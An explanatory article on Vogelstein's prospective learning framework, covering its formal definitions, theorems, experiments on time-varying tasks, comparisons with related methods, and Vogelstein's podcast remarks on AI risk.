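# Joshua Vogelstein's prospective learning and its bearing on AI robustness and safety

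## Why models fail when the world changes, and what Vogelstein proposes

Prospective learning is a framework in machine learning theory for problems in which the data, and sometimes the goal, keep changing after training ends. A prospective learner uses past data to learn how the world is changing and produces a rule whose answers change with it. Most learning theory instead assumes that future data will resemble past data, an approach Vogelstein and his colleagues call retrospective learning.

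Joshua Vogelstein works in biomedical engineering and statistics at Johns Hopkins University. He is best known for helping map the complete wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, and he also works on the theory of learning. He developed the prospective learning framework with Pratik Chaudhari, Konrad Kording, Ashwin De Silva and others.

### Learning in a world that stands still

In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 189 Joshua Vogelstein* (2024), Vogelstein described a camera over a public swimming pool that should raise an alarm if anything falls in at night, when no lifeguard is around. Suppose an engineer building it collects a few thousand photographs of the pool, labels each one "empty" or "someone in the water", and has a program search for a rule that predicts the label from the photograph. The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the rule with the lowest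 average loss on the labeled photographs from among the rules the program can express. The loss measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of mistakes.

The usual explanation for why few mistakes on old photographs should mean few on new ones assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (IID). This means that every photograph, past or future, comes from one fixed probability distribution, and that no photograph has any bearing on the next.

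In 1984 Leslie Valiant built this assumption into a definition of what it means to learn, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Write R(h) for the risk of a rule h, meaning its expected loss on a fresh example, and h* for the best rule available. A learner succeeds if, for any small numbers ε and δ, enough examples let it return a rule ĥ with

P( |R(ĥ) − R(h*)| < ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

"Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the engineer's alarm has an error rate within one percentage point of the best she could have had, unless she collected an unlucky batch of photographs. The chance of such a batch is at most one in twenty. ERM meets this standard when the set of rules contains a good one and is not too rich for the amount of data.

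That formula doesn't include the date of a photograph, so photographs from May and December are interchangeable, and the engineer installs one rule and leaves it in place. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) grant in *Prospective Learning* that the IID assumption has been extremely useful, but they call it "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice".

It fails quickly at the pool. Grime builds up on the lens and the electronics age, so the pictures get murkier. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Here only the inputs have changed, not what counts as a person in the water. If the pool then buys a cleaning robot, the relation between input and label changes too, because a dark shape that used to be a swimmer is now usually the robot. The goal can also change while the inputs and their relation to the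 labels stay the same, for example if the operator decides after a run of false alarms to penalize them more heavily. "Goal" in this literature means the loss that a designer chooses. In much AI safety work, the sense that matters is an aim that a system has picked up in training, which Vogelstein and his coauthors do not discuss.

The grime interested Vogelstein because the designer knows about it beforehand. Lenses get dirty on a fairly regular schedule, so a system that took the date into account could allow for the dirt, or at least alert the operator when to replace the camera.

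### From a military research program to a thesis

Prospective learning grew out of a program on lifelong learning at DARPA, the US military's research agency. A neural network that learns task A and then task B will often do badly on A afterwards, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the program funded research to fix it. Vogelstein told Brain Inspired that his group noticed that if the tasks alternate and the learner isn't told when they switch, the existing methods have to make at least one mistake after each switch before they can respond to it. But if the switches follow a pattern, a learner could predict them. Colleagues who ran animal experiments knew that animals learn to anticipate such patterns. Physiologists rarely keep the timing of their trials fixed, because when they do, the animal's neurons start responding before the reward arrives.

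In January 2022, more than sixty researchers published a white paper, *Prospective Learning: Back to the Future*, under the name the Future Learning Collective. The paper is a manifesto with some formulas but no new theorems or experiments. The collective argues that learning for the future requires four capacities.

Continual learning means acquiring new skills without losing old ones that are still useful, and preferably improving them, as practicing arpeggios helps someone who is learning Mozart. According to a footnote, a machine with unlimited memory and computing time could largely manage this by storing all its data and retraining from scratch whenever new data came in. The problem is hard only when resources are limited, as they are for every real learner.

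Constraints are built-in assumptions that narrow the set of rules a learner has to search. The collective relies here on an old theorem that, for any fixed learning algorithm and any sample size, the algorithm does arbitrarily badly on some distribution. So no learner can learn everything quickly, and one that copes well with the future needs the right assumptions about how its world tends to change.

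Curiosity means acting to get information that will be useful later, even when another action would bring more reward now. This can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. In favorable cases, when a passive learner needs n examples, a learner that chooses its own needs a number that grows like ln n. When n is 10,000, ln n is about nine.

The collective also proposes causal estimation, which means learning what causes what. With good weather records, you can estimate how likely wet grass is given rain, and how likely rain is given wet grass. But you can't tell from either probability whether running a sprinkler will make it rain. Causal mechanisms tend to persist when correlations change, so the collective considers them the most useful thing to know in an unfamiliar situation, though the later mathematical theory does not use them.

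The white paper cites animal behavior as evidence that such learning exists. Western scrub-jays hide food for later. Experiments found that they stop using places where the weather spoils the food or competitors steal it, and that jays watched by another bird will hide their food again in private, as if they expected the watcher to come for it. The second finding is stronger evidence, because a bird that avoids a spot where it has lost food may simply be reacting to the loss, as a retrospective learner could. Moving food before anyone has stolen it looks more like anticipation. But the collective says that nobody had yet run careful experiments to measure prospective learning as a whole, so the animal evidence supports the capacities one at a time.

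All of this assumes that the world is changing "somewhat predictably", as the white paper puts it. Its modest examples are sunny weather turning to rain and traffic switching from the right side of the road to the left. Without some such assumption, the collective says, the problem would be intractable or even uncomputable. When the podcast's host asked whether adding time could ever do harm, Vogelstein said it could, because time is one more variable, and if it carries no usable signal, it adds noise and makes the predictions worse. He expects that time will almost always be worth including, but he called that an empirical question.

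The papers since 2022 have tried to make the assumption exact. In *Prospective Learning* (2023), De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues gave a first formal definition and conjectured that sequences of tasks fall into three groups: those that ordinary PAC learning can handle, those that only a prospective learner can handle, and those too complicated for either. The 2024 NeurIPS paper proved that ERM with time as an extra input approaches the best achievable risk under certain conditions, and that ERM without it can fail.

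*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025), by Yuxin Bai, Cecelia Shuai, De Silva and others, revisited and extended the 2024 method. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025), by Bai, Aranyak Acharyya, De Silva and others, extended the framework from prediction to action, where what a learner does now affects what it will face later. De Silva then brought this work together in his doctoral thesis at Johns Hopkins, *Prospective Learning and Control* (2026), with Vogelstein and Chaudhari as his advisors. He sums up the message as "time is cheap": giving a model the time as an input is a trivial change, and he argues that it transforms what the model can do.

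### What the authors claim about deployed systems

The collective's leading example of failure in the white paper is a self-driving car whose vision system, trained in cities, failed to recognize a tractor trailer crossing a road in the country. The same sentence also mentions medical diagnosis systems applied to groups that are scarce in the training data. Both examples fit poorly with the later theory. The car faced a change of place, so adding the time to its inputs would not have helped it predict the trailer, and more city driving would not have revealed a schedule on which trailers appear. Of the four capacities, causal estimation seems most likely to have helped.

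Vogelstein's favorite example is Google Flu Trends, which tried to predict flu levels from what people were searching for. It did worse than the most naive model possible, which predicts whatever happened last time. He attributes this to Google's failure to deal properly with time, and he told Brain Inspired that a lot of AI's technical failures, where a system doesn't perform as its designer intended, have the same cause. But the example only partly supports his argument, because the naive model won without anticipating anything. It kept up with the latest figure, which a retrospective system also does if its owners update it often enough.

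In their 2024 paper, De Silva and colleagues write that AI today is "brittle to changes in distribution and goals", and that deployed systems have proved "extremely fragile in certain real-world settings". When a model goes stale, engineers usually retrain it on fresh data, then do the same again some months later. De Silva and colleagues argue that the designer of a deployed system cares about its performance on all the data it will ever see, and so must take time into account to avoid retraining periodically "*ad infinitum*".

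They offer this as motivation and don't estimate how much retraining a prospective learner would avoid. Some retraining would surely still be needed, since a learner that has picked up one pattern of change has no advantage when that pattern breaks. Kording makes a similar claim, also without an experiment to support it, in *Prospective Learning*, an undated blog post about the project. He writes that traditional methods often need retraining or manual intervention when the environment shifts, and that a complete prospective framework would plan for change and so make systems more robust in robotics, finance or even language modeling.

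De Silva's thesis adds the claim that sounds most like a safety concern, that models can "fail silently, producing confident but wrong predictions" when the future differs from the past. At the pool, that would be a camera with a filthy lens reporting "empty" night after night with a high confidence score. Nothing in ERM makes the score drop when the pictures become unfamiliar. Prospective learning tries to reduce the number of wrong predictions, but it does not make the remaining ones easier to notice. Near the end of the thesis, De Silva lists knowing when one's own predictions are likely to be wrong among the things the framework does not model.

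Vogelstein's diagnosis seems sound to observers and critics alike, but his remedy has so far worked only on problems its developers built to have a learnable pattern. The 2024 experiments used artificial data and two standard collections of small images, and the paper concludes that it remains to be seen in which real-world applications the method will outperform PAC learning. On the podcast that same year, Vogelstein nevertheless made what he called a "somewhat obnoxious prediction" that basically all AI would be using the principles of prospective learning within five to seven years, or by about 2029 to 2031. In May 2026, his student was still writing that the framework needs real-world validation and that showing practical benefits in deployed systems is the ultimate test of its usefulness.

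### Vogelstein on AI risk

Neither the 2022 white paper nor the 2024 paper discusses alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The white paper comes closest to ethics in its last lines, which mention the "deep ethical debt" that intelligence research owes to the society that enables it and to the people it affects most directly.

Vogelstein discussed AI risk in the last ten minutes of the podcast of June 29, 2024, when the host asked for his view of "AI doomerism", the worry that AI will eventually kill everyone. He answered that AI is a powerful tool, so it will both harm and help lots of people, and that nobody needs to guess about the future to see this because the harm is already happening. He was much more interested in who is being hurt today, especially the billions of people who are affected by AI and have no say in it.

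The host objected that human extinction would surely be the worst outcome. Vogelstein replied that the worst outcome depends on who you are, and that for someone AI kills today, it has already happened. He said he does not know the right probabilities or costs and would not tell others what to worry about, but he did not say that the long-term risk is small. He also pointed out that effort spent on a distant danger can be wasted. For example, if an asteroid wipes out life in 100 years, it will not matter that AI would have done so in 200. That is a fair point about uncertainty, but it is a weak argument against anyone who expects the danger within a decade or two.

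Vogelstein expects prospective methods to make AI more efficient, but he said he worries about who is in charge of AI today and what more efficient AI would mean for everyone else on the planet.

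## What prospective learning is, what is proved and how it was tested

The engineer at the swimming pool chose one rule and judged it on photographs from one distribution. Prospective learning changes what counts as data, what the learner must produce and how to score it.

### Three changes to the standard setup

The data become a stochastic process, a sequence of random quantities in time:

Z = (Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, …), with Z_t = (X_t, Y_t).

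X_t is the input at time t (the photograph) and Y_t is its label. Their distribution can differ from one moment to the next, and what happens now can depend on what happened before. The 2023 version of the theory used a list of distributions, one per moment. De Silva explains that such a list can't express dependence between moments. It would give the chance of rain on Tuesday and the chance of rain on Wednesday, but not whether a wet Tuesday makes a wet Wednesday more likely.

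The learner's product changes too. Instead of one predictor it is a sequence of them:

h = (h₁, h₂, h₃, …).

After seeing the data so far, the learner chooses a sequence of predictors, one h_t for each future time t. The sequence is equivalent to a single function h(t, x) that takes the time and the datum as inputs, so the learner doesn't have to store an infinite list. A time-agnostic predictor is the special case where all the h_t are the same.

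Finally, the score covers the whole future. The prospective loss is

ℓ̄_t(h, Z) = lim sup (τ → ∞) of (1/τ) · Σ ℓ(s, h_s(X_s), Y_s), summed from s = t + 1 to s = t + τ.

In words, take the average loss over the next τ steps and let τ grow without limit. (The "lim sup" deals with averages that never settle down, by taking the highest level they keep coming back to.) The loss ℓ has the time s as one of its arguments, and this is how changing goals get into the theory. When the pool operator starts to penalize false alarms more heavily, ℓ changes. The prospective risk is the expected value of this loss, given the past:

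R_t(h) = E[ ℓ̄_t(h, Z) | z₁, …, z_t ].

The Bayes risk R*_t is the lowest risk that any learner with the same past could reach. With IID data it is a fixed number, but in prospective learning it can depend on what has happened so far.

Because the loss is averaged over an endless future, no finite run of mistakes affects it. A rule that is wrong for the first million steps and right ever after has a loss of zero. A rare disaster can also have almost no effect on an average. *Prospective Learning* (the 2024 paper) says in a footnote that expected loss may not be enough in some settings, such as managing a portfolio, where people also care about risk, but its theory doesn't go further into this.

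### Four kinds of changing data

Four scenarios in the 2024 paper illustrate the definitions. In the examples the input never changes, so the learner is only predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s.

In Scenario 1 the data are IID, so this is ordinary PAC learning. If the label is 1 with probability 0.2 at every step, for example, the best policy is to always answer 0, which is wrong 20% of the time, and knowing the time doesn't help.

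In Scenario 2 the data are still independent, but their distribution changes. Now the label is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times:

| Answer | Error at odd times | Error at even times | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 at odd times, 1 at even times | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Always giving the same answer is no better than tossing a coin. Alternating between the two answers reduces the error to 20%, the Bayes risk. The pattern doesn't have to be built into the learner. One version in the paper did not assume that the two probabilities were linked, and another did not assume that the distribution changed at every step. Both still reached the Bayes risk but needed more data.

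In Scenario 3 the data also depend on one another. The example is a two-state Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. At each step the label stays the same with probability 0.1 and flips with probability 0.9. Guessing the opposite of the last label is therefore wrong only 10% of the time one step ahead. But the learner has to predict the whole future at once, and because the label occasionally fails to flip, its guesses become less reliable the further ahead they are. The error for a guess k steps ahead is (1 − 0.8^k)/2, which is 18% at two steps and about 45% at ten. The long-run average error is therefore 0.5 even for the best learner, the same as for random guessing.

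To leave something worth predicting, the team switches to a discounted loss, which gives the near future more weight:

(1 − γ) · Σ γ^(s−t−1) · ℓ(h_s(X_s), Y_s), summed over all s > t.

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, each step counts for 10% less than the one before it, and the Bayes risk drops to 0.357. A learner can approach this risk by estimating the chance of a flip from past data and projecting the chain forward.

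Scenario 4 covers cases where the learner's predictions affect what happens next, as in reinforcement learning. The example is a chain in which the chance of staying in the same state can depend on the prediction. In the simulation, however, that chance is 0.1 whatever the learner predicts, so the predictions have no effect and the problem reduces to the Markov chain of Scenario 3. The team left more elaborate experiments with feedback for later, and the 2025 foraging work took them up.

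### What the theorem says

The theory adapts Valiant's definition of success. A family of processes is strongly learnable if some learner, once it has seen a long enough past, satisfies

P( R_t(h) − R*_t < ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for any small ε and δ. It is weakly learnable if some learner can reliably beat chance by a fixed margin.

Time-agnostic ERM can choose only among fixed predictors. On some processes it is not even a weak learner, and on others it is a weak learner but not a strong one (Proposition 1). The proof of the first claim uses a process similar to the alternating example. Suppose the input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the right label for each flips between odd and even times. A fixed rule's answer for each input is then right at either odd or even times and wrong at the others, so the rule is wrong half the time overall.

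For the second claim, add a third input, 0, and let only its label flip while the other two keep theirs. A fixed rule can now get two inputs right always and the third half the time. If the labels contain no noise, it errs on a sixth of the data, which beats a coin but falls short of the zero that an alternating rule achieves. (The published proof puts the figure at a third, apparently because it adds the error rates for odd and even times without averaging them. The conclusion survives.)

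More data would not help in either case, because the set of fixed rules doesn't contain the right kind of answer. De Silva calls these "failures of representation". The proposition is therefore less surprising than it may sound, since it means that a constant cannot follow something that alternates.

Prospective ERM removes the restriction. It searches a class of sequences for the one that minimizes

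(1/t) · Σ ℓ(s, h_s(x_s), y_s), summed from s = 1 to s = t.

Prospective ERM is ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) on data with time stamps. The version in the theorem minimizes the largest of several running averages, as a finite stand-in for the lim sup. According to the paper, using the simpler formula changes only how much data the learner needs. By Theorem 1, prospective ERM is a strong learner under two conditions.

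The class of sequences must eventually contain some whose risk is close to the Bayes risk. If the grime on the pool camera follows a yearly cycle, the class must include sequences with a yearly cycle. The class can grow as data accumulate, and it should start small because a learner with little data and a huge number of rules to choose from will overfit.

The average loss on past data must also eventually be close to the long-run loss on future data, for every sequence in the class at once. A class containing every possible sequence fails this condition, because it includes one that reproduces all the past labels but is wrong at every moment from tomorrow on. That sequence has zero past loss, so ERM may select it. A class of sequences that repeat every 40 steps has no such member, because one cycle determines the rest of the sequence.

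Theorem 2 shows that the second condition is achievable whenever near-optimal sequences can be found in a countable class, one whose members can be listed one by one. The method is to let the class grow slowly enough. How slowly depends on which processes could be generating the data, so someone has to know or assume what those processes are, and no finite record can confirm that the real process is among them. The 2024 paper criticizes the IID assumption for the same defect. Prospective learning's assumption is more general than PAC learning's, but it is no easier to test.

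The theorem also covers only a finite family of processes, so it does not apply to the family of all steady drifts, for example, because their possible speeds form a continuum. It is asymptotic, so it guarantees eventual success but gives no bound on how long that takes. Nobody knows whether weak learnability implies strong learnability in prospective learning, as it does in PAC learning when the learner must handle any distribution.

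The theory gives sample sizes only for periodic processes. Learning a cycle of T steps amounts to solving T separate problems, each with 1/T of the data, and the amount of data needed grows at most linearly with T. The formula is very conservative. For a cycle of 40 steps, it requires at least 64,000 observations to guarantee a risk within 0.2 of the best available, while in the experiments a small network needed a few hundred for such a cycle.

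The guarantee holds for a learner that finds the best sequence in its class. In practice, people train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, and the theorem does not show that SGD will find that sequence. De Silva acknowledges this gap and relies on experiments to suggest that it is small.

### The experiments

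The simplest test used artificial data and alternated between two tasks every 20 steps. Each input was a number between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. In one task the label was the number's sign, and in the other it was the opposite sign.

The other tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of ten kinds of object. The team numbered the ten classes in each dataset and made four overlapping tasks, covering classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10. Each task renumbers its classes from 1, so an image from class 6 has the label 3 in the second task and 1 in the third. The tasks rotated in a fixed order, each lasting 10 steps, so a full cycle again took 40 steps. The network received the image and the time, but not which task was active.

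The team compared prospective ERM with three existing methods:

- Follow-the-Leader trains a network on all past data, as ordinary ERM does.
- Online SGD updates one network at every step, using the latest eight examples.
- Bayesian gradient descent, a continual learning method, maintains a probability distribution over the network's weights and updates it as data arrive.

Each learner trained on the first t examples and then predicted the rest of the sequence, up to tens of thousands of steps, without further training. The team repeated this for 15 to 40 values of t and averaged the results over five random seeds. Random guessing gives a risk of 0.5 on the artificial data and 0.742 on the images, where the learner guesses among five, four, four and three labels in turn.

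Prospective ERM reached a risk of zero on the artificial data by about t = 400. On MNIST its risk fell below 0.1 by t = 2,000, and on CIFAR-10 it fell below 0.2 by t = 15,000. The other methods did far worse on all three datasets, and De Silva reports that Follow-the-Leader was at or near chance throughout.

In a harder set of tests, corresponding to Scenario 3, the schedule switched every 10 steps between two pairs of tasks, and a Markov chain determined which task within each pair was active. The time step is enough to identify the pair but not the active task, so even the best learner has to hedge between its two tasks. Prospective ERM again approached the Bayes risk, though more slowly, and the baselines did not.

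None of the three baselines receives the time as an input, so their performance on tasks like these largely follows from Proposition 1. The experiments also show that an ordinary network, trained in the ordinary way, can find the pattern when it does receive the time.

The team can be criticized for building tasks that change predictably. *Prospective Learning* argues that this was necessary because the tasks in standard continual learning benchmarks don't follow a predictable sequence, so prospective learning "would not be meaningful" there. This is a fair answer if the aim is to test the theorem, but it leaves open how often real data change predictably.

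In two further experiments in the paper's appendix, prospective ERM's advantage over Follow-the-Leader depended on a fixed schedule. Both experiments switched between two tasks using a Markov chain with a 0.1 chance of staying on the same task at each step. When the chain was reset to the first task every 10 steps, prospective ERM approached the Bayes risk, but Follow-the-Leader did not. Without the resets, the two methods did about equally well, even under a discounted loss, although the near future was still partly predictable. The network received the time as an input but had no information about what had just happened, and without the resets the time was little help in predicting the task.

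A second complaint is that the comparison is unfair to the baselines. Online SGD is designed to keep updating in use, but the test freezes it at time t and scores it on thousands of later steps. The paper considers a version of this objection, asking why a learner should minimize anything except its current loss if its predictions don't affect the future. It answers that a learner can minimize current loss without modeling how the data change, but must model every kind of variation to minimize future loss, because missing even a small one can lead to a large loss. The paper grants that the two aims are similar when the data change slowly.

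On the artificial data, the team plotted each method's current loss as well as its long-run risk, and the baselines' loss rose sharply at every switch. This is some direct evidence that constant updating has a drawback, but how much it matters depends on how often the task switches. A learner that needs eight examples to recover would spend 40% of its time recovering if the task switched every 20 steps, and under 1% if it switched every thousand. Updating is clearly better in the Markov chain of Scenario 3, where a forecaster who sees each label before guessing the next is wrong 10% of the time, while no frozen learner can get below 50% error in the long run.

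How realistic the frozen test is therefore depends on whether labels keep coming after deployment. At the pool they probably don't, because nobody is marking which of last night's photographs had a swimmer in them, so the frozen test is realistic there. For a system that predicts tomorrow's sales and learns the answer the next day, a fair test would have let the baselines update.

### How the time goes in

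A prospective learner trains on times up to t and then has to answer for later ones, so the times it will meet in use always lie outside its training range. If the network simply receives the number of the step, it will soon be looking at numbers larger than any it has seen, and its behavior there is anyone's guess. The solution is a time embedding, a set of numbers by which the time is presented to the network. The 2024 experiments used sines and cosines, known as Fourier features:

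φ(t) = (sin ω₁t, …, sin ω₂₅t, cos ω₁t, …, cos ω₂₅t), with ω_i = π/i.

These features repeat, so a feature with a period of 40 has the same value at step 5,005 as at step 5. This makes predicting the distant future like predicting something familiar. The 25 frequencies have periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps, including 40, the exact length of the cycle in both the artificial and the image tasks. The network still had to learn which features mattered, but it had one with the right period from the start. None of the periods would have matched a lens that gets dirty on a yearly cycle, with one step per day.

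*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* tested what happens when the embedding doesn't suit the process. Bai, Shuai and colleagues used a periodic task and a task in which the inputs and the boundary between the two labels drifted steadily in one direction. Fourier features failed on the drifting task because they repeat, while the boundary never returns to an earlier position. Polynomial features (t, t², t³ and so on) handled the drifting task but failed on the periodic one.

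The results also depended on smaller details that Theorem 1 does not address. The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, also encodes position with sines and cosines, but mostly at very low frequencies. Networks using those frequencies did poorly on the MNIST tasks. On CIFAR-10, the team got its good results by introducing the embedding after the layers that process the image. Moving it to the network's input, next to the raw pixels, raised the risk by almost 0.2.

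You have to choose the form in which the network receives the time, which amounts to guessing how the world will change, so De Silva's slogan that time is cheap is only half right. He suggests that a learner might select an embedding from a library by testing the candidates on past data, or learn its own. He leaves open whether any compact embedding suits every process.

The method also works with models other than neural networks. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* also gave the Fourier features to gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. On both a periodic process and one containing a Markov chain, the trees approached the Bayes risk faster than the neural network, even when two of their input columns were pure noise. Trees that weren't given the time did not converge consistently.

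The same paper dropped two simplifying assumptions of the earlier experiments, that examples arrive regularly and that the network can store them. A network still learned the periodic task when some steps had no examples and others had several. A network that could store past examples and train on them repeatedly reached the best achievable risk after about 250 examples, while one that saw each example only once needed nearly ten times as many.

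## How it compares with domain adaptation, continual learning and causal methods

Researchers already had many ways of dealing with changing data, and people who hear about prospective learning tend to ask how it differs from the one they know. The 2024 *Prospective Learning* compares it with eight alternatives in an appendix titled "Isn't this just...". The first three columns below condense that comparison. The last column adds the same test for each, the harshest form of the alternating example, in which two tasks take turns on a fixed schedule and each reverses the other's labels.

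| Approach | Assumption about the data | Number of best rules | When labels flip on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | One change, from source to target | 1 or 2 | Solves one task and fails the other |
| Continual learning | Tasks come at random from a fixed pool | One per task | Relearns after each flip |
| Online learning | None | 1 | Promises only to match a coin toss |
| Forecasting | A stochastic process | One per time step | Can predict flips up to a set horizon |
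| Prospective learning | A stochastic process | One per time step | Can predict every flip |

Forecasting looks almost identical to prospective learning. According to the appendix, the main difference is that a forecaster uses a time horizon fixed in advance, while a prospective learner must give an answer for any future time. Probabilistic forecasting can also reach any future time by feeding each forecast into the next, but numerical errors then build up, according to the same appendix.

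### Domain adaptation

Suppose a hospital has thousands of labeled scans from an old machine and a few dozen from a new one. Domain adaptation treats the old scans as a source and the new ones as a target, and tries to minimize error on the target alone. A common method is to choose the rule that minimizes

α · (average loss on target data) + (1 − α) · (average loss on source data),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the target data count.

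This fails when the labels flip back and forth, because any value of α produces one fixed rule, which is wrong half the time. *Prospective Learning* says its framework is equivalent to the classical distribution shift setting when the process has only two distributions. The alternating example has only two distributions but doesn't fit that setting, so the equivalence also requires the change to happen just once, as the appendix says of transfer learning.

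De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) found in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that, even with a single change of distribution, a little data from outside the target distribution can help while a lot of the same data hurts. Whether such data helps can therefore depend on how much of it there is, as well as on how similar it is to the target.

Their simplest case has two classes of numbers, one centered on −5 and the other on 5, both with a standard deviation of 10. The foreign data are the same except that both classes sit 1.6 higher. The learner doesn't know which examples are foreign. It averages each class and puts its threshold halfway between the two averages, when the best threshold for the target is zero. With n target examples and m foreign ones, the threshold's expected squared error is

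(1.6m / (n + m))² + 100 / (n + m).

The first term is the bias from foreign examples, which pull the threshold upward. The second is variance, which falls with more examples of any kind. With 100 target examples, the total is 1.0 with no foreign examples, 0.90 with 28 and 1.47 with 200.

Classification error is also lowest with 28 foreign examples, but the effect is tiny. The error is 0.3094 with no foreign examples, 0.3093 with 28 and 0.3098 with 200. Using 28 instead of none avoids about one mistake per 12,000 cases, so this example proves little more than that the dip can exist.

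The effect is larger in deep networks, where the curves move by whole percentage points. The team trained networks to tell birds from cats and added rotated copies of such images as foreign data. Slightly rotated images lowered the error no matter how many the team added. With images rotated by 60 or 135 degrees, the error fell at first and then rose as the team added more. The error also fell and then rose when the target data were photographs and the foreign data were sketches. When the team added ImageNet pictures to a CIFAR-10 task with the same classes, more data kept helping because the two collections are similar enough. The dip generally faded as the number of target examples grew.

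Choosing α well removed the problem, whereas data augmentation, pretraining and tuning the training settings did not. De Silva and colleagues present choosing α as a proof of concept, because it requires knowing which examples are foreign and having spare target data to tune α on, and they say both conditions are hard to meet in practice.

The 2024 paper makes the Gaussian problem prospective by applying the shift at every other step. With the numbers above, its formulas give a long-run error of 30.91% for the best fixed rule and 30.85% for a rule that follows the schedule. Knowing the schedule therefore prevents about six mistakes in 10,000 predictions, whereas with flipped labels it prevents mistakes on half of all predictions. The benefit depends on how much the right answer changes, and plenty of real drift may be closer to the Gaussian case than to flipped labels.

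Domain adaptation is the better tool when the change has nothing to do with time. De Silva's thesis gives an example that uses real brain recordings to classify a person's mental workload. Training data for a new person are scarce, so the method combines a classifier fitted to that person with the average of classifiers fitted to other people. The median gain in balanced accuracy over the person's own classifier was 9.3 percentage points when 5% of the new person's data were available for training, and 0.9 points when half were. A prospective learner would have no advantage here, because the change is from one person to another rather than over time.

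### Continual and online learning

Continual learning is mainly about not forgetting old tasks, whereas a prospective learner is judged on future ones. In many standard versions of continual learning, the learner is also told when the task switches, which a prospective learner is not. Meta-learning trains a model to pick up new tasks from very few examples. It usually treats the tasks as random draws, so the best guess about the next task is the most common one. A meta-learner could therefore learn to recover very quickly from a flip, but it would still need at least one example after each flip to detect it.

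The 2023 version of *Prospective Learning* includes a small experiment showing how this kind of adaptation can cause repeated errors. Two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 500 steps, and the learner received one new example at each step. Online gradient descent, which keeps adjusting its rule to the latest data, made a burst of errors at every switch and recovered slowly as it unlearned one task to learn the other. Follow-the-Leader, which fits one rule to all past data, learned the first task and failed completely at the second.

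Adapting is still the better policy when switches come at irregular times and labels arrive soon afterwards. It also works when a change has never happened before. A prospective learner that has learned a 500-step cycle will go on switching every 500 steps after the cycle stops, unless someone retrains it. A system could do both, predicting the changes that follow a pattern and correcting itself after the others. De Silva similarly argues that a learner able to anticipate tasks has less to correct afterwards.

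Online learning is more pessimistic. It assumes nothing about where the data come from, and an adversary may even be choosing them. Since no learner can promise a low error rate on those terms, the theory promises low regret:

regret = (learner's total loss) − (total loss of the best fixed rule in hindsight).

When labels flip on a schedule, the best fixed rule is wrong half the time. A learner that tosses a coin therefore has roughly zero regret, and the guarantee is true but useless. (The 2024 paper calls Follow-the-Leader a no-regret algorithm. That holds for some well-behaved losses, but rapidly alternating data are the textbook case in which it fails, and it can do worse than the coin.)

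But nothing forces online learning to compare itself with fixed rules. A standard result, set out in Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, concerns a learner that follows the advice of N "experts" and trusts each according to its record. Over T steps, its expected number of mistakes exceeds the best expert's by at most

√( (T/2) · ln N ).

The experts can be schedules. With 50 candidate schedules and 10,000 steps, the bound is about 140 extra mistakes, or 1.4% of steps, for any sequence of data. The learner will find the right schedule if it is among the candidates, and will otherwise do nearly as well as the best of them. Prospective ERM has no such guarantee.

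However, the online learner must see the right answer after every step, or at least often. The pool camera's owner can't supply those answers, and a prospective learner doesn't need them once trained. When regular feedback is available, though, online learning over time-based rules seems to provide much of what prospective learning offers, with a stronger guarantee.

### Temporal domain generalization

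Temporal domain generalization is the closest alternative to prospective learning, though the 2024 paper's comparison table omits it. It uses labeled data from several past periods, such as the years 2015 to 2020, to train a model meant to do well in the next period without any data from that period. As in prospective learning, the aim is to learn how the data are changing.

Some of its methods also give a network the time as an input. *Training for the Future*, a 2021 paper by Anshul Nasery and colleagues, did this and penalized abrupt changes in the network's behavior between nearby times. In 2022, Guangji Bai, Chen Ling and Liang Zhao instead used a recurrent network to track how a classifier's weights changed from period to period and to generate the weights for the next one. Time was therefore already in use as a network input before Vogelstein's group used it in 2024. The group added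 a definition of success over an unlimited future, a proof that fixed rules can fail by that definition, and conditions under which time-based rules succeed.

These methods mostly assume that change is gradual, so they suit fashions, vocabularies and populations that drift, but are poorly suited to labels that flip overnight. They also need to be accurate for only the next period or two, which is often all an engineer who retrains every year cares about. Prospective ERM can also represent gradual drift, given a suitable time embedding.

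In 2022, Huaxiu Yao and colleagues released *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for this problem. It contains five collections of dated, real data: American yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and research paper titles. They tested 13 existing methods, including some from continual learning and domain generalization. Performance dropped by an average of 20% between data from the training period and later data, and none of the methods closed the gap.

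Wild-Time would be an obvious test for prospective learning, because its changes are real and nobody designed them to have a learnable pattern. The group has not published experiments on it. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) still used constructed processes, and the prediction experiments in De Silva's thesis (May 2026) use artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Until someone runs the comparison, there is no evidence that prospective ERM would beat the specialized methods or plain retraining on data like Wild-Time's. Yearbook portraits, for instance, offer fewer than a hundred yearly steps, and a network may not be able to find a pattern in hairstyles from so few.

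### Causal methods

All the approaches so far try to follow change or recover from it, while causal methods look for something that doesn't change. A model that recognizes cows by the grass behind them will fail on a cow at the beach, but the animal's shape is the same in both places.

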